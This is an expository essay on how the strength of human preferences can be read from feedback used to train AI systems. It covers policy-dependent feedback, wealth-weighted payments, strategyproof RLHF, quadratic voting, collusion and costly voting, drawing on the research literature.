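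Ho and colleagues had 39 people give feedback to cartoon dogs on a grid with a path, a house and a garden that the dogs had to avoid. People gave feedback with a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). For 36 of them, the feedback contained at least one loop that a dog could repeat to gain more reward than punishment. One loop went up the path, through the forbidden garden and back to the start, for an average total of +1.20. If the dogs had treated the feedback as reward to maximize, it would therefore have encouraged them to walk through the garden.

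People also differed in what they rewarded. About 15 mostly rewarded correct moves, while 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted square, even if the dog was heading away from the house. Although the slider was continuous, 79% of responses were at or very near one of its five labeled points, so small differences in signal size would mostly reflect where the designers had put the labels.

The loops were equally common whether the scale showed only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, or only scolding and praise. In later experiments, people teaching simulated learners that responded to their feedback still tended to use it as communication. Giving feedback cost these teachers nothing, and Ho and colleagues leave the effect of costs to future work. Having to pay for each treat might discourage people from rewarding every step, but paying could also be a way to communicate.

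In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without making the target worse off to be as effective as one that does make the target worse off. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people think punishments send different messages depending on whether they are aimed at the action or at the person. When recipients misunderstood which kind they had received, people expected them to act on that misunderstanding. The size of a payment to reject an AI's answer would not show what the person objected to, so a developer would also need to ask.

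### Praise for improvement, blame for relapse

Feedback also depends on what the learner was doing before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Some saw a "bad" dog that had walked straight across those squares, some an "alright" dog that had taken a detour, and some a "good" dog that had taken the best route. After two rounds, every dog took the detour. The table shows people's average feedback on its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

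| Dog's earlier behavior | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but on average people rewarded the bad dog for it, as an improvement, and punished the others. A developer who treated the feedback as a measure of the step's value would get contradictory results.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects an action's "advantage", which is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does:

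advantage = value of the action − average value of the learner's current behavior

Suppose a dangerous answer about a drug dose is worth 0, a vague answer 60 and a correct answer 100. The table shows the feedback that this formula predicts for models that almost always give one of these answers.

| Model's usual answer | Feedback on the dangerous answer | Feedback on the vague answer | Feedback on the correct answer |
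|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0 | +60 | +100 |
| Vague | −60 | 0 | +40 |
| Correct | −100 | −40 | 0 |

The vague answer gets praise or blame depending on the model's usual behavior, but the gap between the vague and dangerous answers is always 60. A developer could therefore learn about preference strength by comparing feedback on two answers from the same model at the same time. Comparing feedback from different months could be misleading if the model has changed in between.

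The formula also explains why trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Once the model almost always gives the correct answer, the trainer stops praising that answer, although it is as valuable as ever. MacGlashan and colleagues report that a robot can unlearn a behavior if its training method treats feedback as a fixed score and the trainer gradually stops giving praise.

People follow the formula only roughly. It predicts no feedback for an alright dog that repeats its usual detour, but people punished that dog. It also predicts the harshest feedback for a good dog that gets worse, but people were no harsher on it than on the alright dog. They may have judged each dog partly against the best route and partly against what it had done before.

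MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into a training method called COACH and used it to teach a robot five behaviors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to deep neural networks. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can learn worse behavior than it should, even when feedback reflects advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges when feedback reflects advantage, a fixed reward or just the correctness of an action. Such methods can help a machine learn what a teacher wants, but they don't measure how strongly the teacher wants it.

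### "Change this now"

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers can use larger signals to show which behaviors are most urgent to learn, so a harsh signal can mean that even a minor fault needs correcting urgently. Someone deciding how much to pay for such a signal would consider how bad the fault is each time, how often it will recur, and how likely the signal is to stop it.

Suppose a nurse's writing assistant has started to end every draft with a cheerful slogan. Each slogan bothers her by 1 unit, and she expects 200 more. The assistant has also written a wrong drug dose, which was worse by 100 units, but the developer has already fixed most of the problem, so she expects only 0.1 more such errors on average. If a strong signal has a 50% chance of stopping either fault, the nurse's expected gains are:

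- Slogan: 1 × 200 × 0.5 = 100 units
- Wrong dose: 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 units

She should be willing to pay 20 times as much to teach the assistant to drop the slogan as to teach it the correct dose, although a single wrong dose is 100 times as bad as a single slogan. A developer who treated her payments as measures of how bad each fault was would train the reward model to score a slogan as worse than a dangerous dose.

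The developer could avoid this by selling her a better version of one draft and promising not to train on her choice. Her payment would then reflect only the faults in that draft. If the developer also asked what she would pay to prevent each fault in future, the difference between the two amounts would show how much of her signal was about urgency.

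## What happens when many people with unequal means pay for influence?

If a developer adds up what many people will pay, the model will tend to follow the richest people, even when others care more. Developers can correct for wealth, but every correction either discards real differences in how much people care or requires information that payments don't provide. Large groups are also a problem because one person's payment barely changes a model that thousands share.

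Suppose a surgeon wants a chatbot to give longer answers and will pay up to $10 for the change. A cleaner wants shorter answers and will pay up to $2. An extra dollar is worth 0.1 units to the surgeon and 1 unit to the cleaner, so the change she wants is worth 1 unit to her and the change he wants is worth 2 units to him. He cares twice as much, but she outbids him five to one. (This comparison assumes a common unit for the two of them, which their choices alone can't establish.)

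### Three corrections for wealth

The developer could divide each person's payments by that person's average payment, much as Whitfill and Slocum scaled their annotators' prices. If the surgeon pays $20 on average and the cleaner pays $1, a $10 payment from her counts as 0.5 and a $2 payment from him counts as 2, so his preference prevails.

A banker who is as rich as the surgeon also wants longer answers but hardly cares what chatbots do. He pays 50 cents for a typical change and offers $1 for this one, which is worth only 0.1 units to him. After scaling, his $1 counts as 2, the same as the cleaner's $2. Scaling can't distinguish people who pay little because they are poor from those who pay little because they don't care.

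Another remedy is to give everyone the same budget of artificial credits, which nobody can buy or sell. Like scarce tokens, credits remove the direct effect of wealth, but they don't show who cares more overall, because the banker and the cleaner get the same number and have no other use for them. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) raises the same problem with surveys that use credits.

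The third option is to multiply each payment by an estimate of what a dollar is worth to the payer. This would give exactly the right answer if the estimates were accurate. The table compares the remedies, assuming that the surgeon and the banker each earn ten times as much as the cleaner. Under the credit remedy, each person spreads 100 credits over ten typical requests in proportion to how much they care about each one.

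| Way of counting | Surgeon (longer) | Banker (longer) | Cleaner (shorter) | Which side wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Shorter |
| Dollars | 10 | 1 | 2 | Longer |
| Dollars divided by the person's average | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Longer |
| Credits | 5 | 20 | 20 | Longer |
| Dollars, if a dollar's value falls in proportion to income | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Shorter |
| Dollars, if it falls with the square root of income | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2 | Longer |

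The last two rows show how much depends on the assumed value of a dollar. Vickrey's gambles would help only if the same curve applied to everyone. The developer would also have to know people's incomes, which they may hide or misstate, and income is a poor guide to whether they have debts, children or an employer who covers the bill. Weighting dollars by income would also create a loophole. If the cleaner's dollars count ten times as much as the surgeon's, the surgeon could give a few dollars to another cleaner to pay on her behalf.

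### Exaggerating for free

When feedback is free, richer people can't buy more influence, but people can exaggerate to get more. If a developer averages users' ratings from 0 to 10, someone who thinks an answer deserves a 7 has a reason to give it a 10 whenever the average would otherwise be below 7.

Labelers can exaggerate with pairwise labels too, because a reward model infers the strength of preferences from patterns of choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with two labelers. The first cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A is fairly brief and fairly warm, while answer B is briefer but cold. The developer estimates each labeler's values from their labels and chooses the answer with the higher total.

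| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeler's value if they pretend to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the first labeler's lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first labeler gets answer B by labeling as if they disliked warmth as much as they like brevity. They gain 0.25 and the second labeler loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single labeler who pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to no one can make one existing method produce an almost worthless model.

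A method is "strategyproof" if nobody can get a model they like better by labeling dishonestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options. With 100 labelers, either approach can lose 99% of the possible value.

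They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature, then takes the median weight across labelers. To allow for errors in the estimates, it chooses the model with the best worst-case score. Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. If three people give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 6, and the third person instead claims a weight of 600, the median stays at 2 while the average rises from 3 to 201.

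The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- People's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, whether they label honestly or as if they had other values.
- Each person labels enough varied pairs for the developer to estimate their weights.
- The developer can train a model with any combination of the features, within fixed limits.

Under these assumptions, the most that anyone can gain by lying halves when each person gives four times as many labels. The bound on the lost value has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from errors in estimating each person's weights, and it remains even if all the labelers want the same thing. It doubles when the number of labelers doubles, and each labeler would have to give four times as many labels to keep it from growing.

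The last assumption also removes the trade-offs that make preference strength important. If a model can be as warm as possible without being less brief, the developer must decide only whether people want more warmth or less. Apart from its allowance for errors, the median method then amounts to a majority vote on each feature. For the population where 80 people prefer an answer by 1 unit and 20 prefer the alternative by 10, the median favors the first answer, although the alternative is better on average. The guarantee of a good model relies on the median being close to the average when there are many labelers, which isn't true of such a lopsided population.

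Payments can also make honest bidding the best strategy, as in a second-price auction. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several attempts to adapt such payment rules to RLHF, but consider payments often impractical. Honest bidding would still not help the cleaner. If he and the surgeon bid in a second-price auction to set the length of the chatbot's answers, he would honestly bid $2 and she would honestly bid $10, so she would win and pay $2.

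### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, a different pricing rule, lets people buy as many votes as they like, but each vote costs more than the last. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of residents voting on new bicycle lanes. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The city returns the money to residents in equal shares or spends it on the project.

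To see why the price should be the square of the number of votes, suppose that n votes on a chatbot's behavior cost n² cents. A user would gain w cents' worth of value from getting their way, and each vote raises the chance of that by p. The user's expected gain from n votes is

p · w · n − n²

This is largest when n = p · w / 2, so someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If p is 1 in 100, a user who values the change at $2 should buy 1 vote, and a user who values it at $20 should buy 10 votes for a total of $1. In the lopsided population, 80 people with $2 preferences would cast 80 votes, and 20 people with opposing $20 preferences would cast 200. Each side's votes are proportional to the total value it places on the outcome, $160 and $400 respectively.

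A flat price per vote wouldn't work as well. If each vote cost 10 cents, the user with the $20 preference would buy as many as they could afford, because each would be worth 20 cents to them, while the user with the $2 preference would value each vote at only 2 cents and buy none.

The formula holds only if every vote has the same chance of changing the outcome. It also uses what the change is worth to each person in money, so the surgeon would still buy five times as many votes as the cleaner. Quarfoot and colleagues avoided using money by giving each person 100 artificial credits to spend across several proposals. People should divide their credits so that the last one spent on each proposal does equal good, which again makes votes proportional to strength of preference. If one proposal matters 4 units to someone and another matters 3, they should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the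 second, using 64 and 36 credits.

### Credits and rating scales

Quarfoot and colleagues compared quadratic voting with a rating scale in a survey of American voters. About 1,050 people used credits to vote on ten policy proposals, about 1,100 rated the same proposals on a seven-point scale, and about 1,050 others did both. Answering took 132 seconds with credits and 102 seconds with ratings. People revised their answers about five times on average when using credits, compared with once when using ratings.

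Survey respondents then said which issues they wanted more information about so that they could take action. Of those who gave an issue the strongest positive rating, 42.3% wanted information about it, almost the same as the 42.8% of those who cast at least three votes in favor. But within the second group, people who cast more votes were more likely to want information, a difference that the top rating doesn't capture.

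Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *I Can Show What I Really Like*, checked people's stated opinions against their donations. They ran two online experiments, one about social causes and the other about the quality of a video. Participants gave their opinions with either credits or ratings, then decided how much of a possible $35 prize to donate to each cause or to improving each aspect of the video. Credits matched the donations more closely than ratings did when people had enough credits, and the advantage was medium to large.

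It's less clear why credits work better. *In a nutshell* (2022), the researchers' summary on their lab's website, reports a preliminary third experiment in which neither credits with a flat price per vote nor quadratic prices without a budget did significantly better than ratings. The researchers conclude that both a budget and quadratic prices are necessary. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference, especially in a preliminary test.

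Cavaillé and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison, with 3,551 people from a representative panel of Americans. One group rated ten policies, a second group rated them and also said how important each issue was to them personally, and a third group used credits. Participants could then donate part of a possible $100 prize to groups on either side of the debates over guns and immigration. Credits predicted the donations significantly better than ratings alone. Four months later, some participants played games in which they could reward or punish someone for their political donations, and wrote to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. The link between opinions and behavior was at least twice as strong with credits as with ratings.

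Adding the free question about importance strengthened the link by at most 50% on those later tasks, and the increase was not statistically significant on any of them. But the later tests were too small to show that credits were better than ratings with the extra question, so a developer might get part of the benefit from one more free question.

The answers in these three studies didn't decide anything, so nobody could gain influence by exaggerating. The results suggest that a budget helps people think about their priorities, but they don't show whether it would keep people honest if their votes changed a model. Some people may also spend leftover credits on issues that don't matter to them. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect this because they found unexpectedly few zero votes.

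### Buying votes together

Quadratic prices are designed to stop one person from buying a lot of influence, but a group can get around them by splitting up the votes. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten friends who buy one vote each pay only 10 credits in total. A company that wanted a chatbot to recommend its product could buy 100 votes through 100 fake accounts for 100 credits, instead of paying 10,000 through one account. Checking identities would stop the fake accounts, but friends could still split votes among themselves.

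Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public projects, has had this problem with real money. It used a related rule, quadratic funding, in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with one $100 donation gets $100, while a project with 100 donations of $1 gets $10,000. Each funding round has a fixed pool of subsidies, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and Gitcoin scales the subsidies down to fit. A project that mobilizes more small donors therefore leaves less subsidy for the others.

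Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that, even when nobody cheats, quadratic funding gives a project too much money if some of the people involved care about each other's welfare. In their example, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits equally from another, but that person has many friends who donate for their sake. With enough friends, nearly the whole subsidy goes to the second project.

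The researchers interviewed eight people who had managed funding rounds, and six complained that the rule disproportionately rewarded popular projects. Gitcoin now mostly uses a version of the rule that the researchers designed for donors with social ties. An AI developer who sold votes would have to expect similar campaigns by political groups, fan communities and professional associations.

### Why pay when one label changes so little?

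People may also pay too little, because a better model benefits everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 users would each gain $5 if a developer corrected a fault. Each label costs $1 and raises the chance of a correction by 1 in 1,000, so it is worth $5 to the users as a group but only half a cent to the person who pays for it. If users care only about their own gain, nobody will pay, just as selfish players contribute nothing in the public goods game.

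Those who pay anyway probably have another reason, such as the satisfaction of expressing an opinion. Voters in large elections are in a similar position. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, cite an estimate that a single vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Even someone who valued the result at $1 million would have gained less than 2 cents, on average, by voting. The chance was around 1 in 10 million in a few states and less than 1 in a billion in others, but turnout differed far less.

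A little satisfaction from voting can hide large differences in how strongly people prefer an outcome. Suppose each quadratic vote has a 1 in a million chance of changing a chatbot's behavior and gives the buyer 2 cents' worth of satisfaction. A user who values the change at $2 buys about 1.0001 votes, and a user who values it at $20 buys about 1.001. Kaplow and Kominers made a similar argument in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (2017), concluding that social and psychological forces would mostly determine how many votes people bought in a large election.

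A developer can avoid free riding by selling each user a change to their own chatbot, such as shorter answers, because the user then gets the whole benefit. This isn't possible for behavior that affects other people, such as whether a chatbot helps someone harass a neighbor.

### When costly voting favors the greater total

In theory, the effort of responding can make a simple count of votes reflect how much people care. Krishna and Morgan (2015) proved in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* that, under certain conditions, a large election almost certainly picks the option with the greater total value if voting is voluntary and takes effort. Under those conditions, an option preferred by only 10% of people would almost certainly win if they cared more than nine times as much as the other 90%.

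People in the model vote if the value of getting their way, times the chance that their vote is decisive, exceeds their personal cost of voting, which varies at random. When the chance of being decisive is tiny, only people with very low costs vote, and someone who cares ten times as much will bear ten times the cost. If low costs are spread fairly evenly, that person is about ten times as likely to vote.

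Suppose 80,000 users prefer one answer by 1 unit and 20,000 prefer the alternative by 10. If 0.1% of the first group and 1% of the second respond, the alternative wins by 200 votes to 80. The real margin would be narrower because votes for the trailing side are more likely to be decisive, which encourages its supporters to respond. But Krishna and Morgan show that this effect never puts the side with the smaller total strength of preference ahead in the expected count.

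The result depends on several conditions:

- **Costs are unrelated to preferences.** If responding is harder for the cleaner than for the surgeon, people like him will have too little influence.
- **Some people can respond at almost no cost.** A flat fee breaks this condition. If only the strongest preferences are worth the fee, a few passionate people could defeat a much larger group with a greater total value.
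- **People respond only to change the result.** They get no satisfaction from responding.
- **A simple majority decides.** In an earlier draft, Krishna and Morgan (2012) show that a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for a change gives the welfare of its opponents four times as much weight as that of its supporters.

The published version also requires conditions on how uncertain the size of the electorate is, and shows that the wrong option can win when they aren't met.

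The third condition is the least realistic. Suppose 5% of each group enjoy giving feedback and do so whatever the cost. They add 4,000 votes for the first answer and 1,000 for the alternative, far more than the 80 and 200 votes from people who wanted to change the result, so the first answer would win. Kaplow and Kominers point out that even a small benefit from voting itself undermines results like Krishna and Morgan's. Similar results can still hold if people who care more about the outcome also get more satisfaction from voting.

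Voluntary responses may also help when people disagree about facts rather than values. In *Voluntary voting* (2012), Krishna and Morgan find that when voters want the same outcome but have different information, large elections pick the right candidate even if voting is voluntary and costly. This result concerns how confident voters are, rather than how strongly they prefer an outcome, as in the 2015 result.

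### Who bothers to respond?

Kaplow and Kominers also modeled elections in which people vote only because they find it worthwhile in itself. If the costs and satisfactions of voting are unrelated to people's preferences, those who vote are a fair sample of the population, however few they are. A developer would then learn what the majority wants but not how strongly people want it. If the costs and satisfactions are related to preferences, voters can differ from the population in any direction.

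More responses don't necessarily make a sample fairer. In one of Kaplow and Kominers's examples, making the burdens and satisfactions of voting more random reduces turnout towards 50% but makes the voters more representative. Making it easier to respond can also have mixed effects. Kaplow and Kominers cite Funk's research on postal voting, which made voting easier but also reduced the benefit people got from it.

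There is some evidence that effort reflects how strongly people feel. In the study by Cavaillé and colleagues, people with stronger opinions on abortion and the minimum wage wrote more to their senators. People who cast more votes for equal pay were also more likely to be women. Ratings barely showed this pattern because nearly everyone gave strong support. Women stand to gain the most from equal pay, so they plausibly care more about it on average.

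A more demanding system can drive people away. In the same study, 6% of those asked to use credits dropped out, compared with 1% of the others, though the researchers found no sign that party or ideology made a difference. In Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, 65% of people given the version with credits completed it, compared with 68% of those given the version with ratings. The groups who finished were similar in age, income and politics. But all these people had joined survey panels that reward them, and chatbot users who send feedback without a reward may be much less typical.

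### Is the information worth the cost?

Costly signals use up time and money that people could have spent on something else. In Quarfoot and colleagues' study, participants needed an extra 30 seconds to vote with credits, plus 90 seconds for an introductory video. If a million chatbot users did the same, they would spend a total of about 33,000 hours.

Whether a signal is worth the effort it takes depends on how much people's preferences vary. Suppose two users want opposite changes and compete by offering to do tedious work. They raise their offers until one gives up, and the winner then does as much work as the loser had offered. The alternative is to pick the winner by tossing a coin. The table shows the average benefit to the winner, in units of value.

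| How much each user cares | Value to the winner of the contest | Work done | Benefit after the work | Benefit from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 (90% chance) or 100 (10% chance) | 19.8 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 10.9 |

In the first case, the contest usually picks the right user but wastes more than it gains. In the second, the contest is worthwhile because a few preferences matter far more than the rest. Dangerous errors could produce such large differences, as in the three-prompt example, where one improvement was worth 500 times as much as another.

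In *The Benefits of Costly Voting*, Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010) found that a cost of voting can make a group better off when many voters care very little but the average value is high enough. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner treated any money that leaves the group as a loss. They found that when the distribution of preferences meets a standard regularity condition, the best rule uses no payments and requires only a fixed share of votes.

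A developer who charged for feedback could remove most of the waste by returning the money to users in equal shares, but time and effort can't be returned.

Developers can also pay for feedback instead of charging for it. In *VickreyFeedback* (2024), Zhang and Duan propose that a developer buy answers for preference data through an auction. Several language models answer the same prompt and declare the quality of their answers. The developer keeps the best two and pays for both at the rate of the second-best. Training then gives up to 50% more weight to pairs with a larger gap in declared quality. The prices depend on what the suppliers declare, so they don't measure how much any user wants the better answer.
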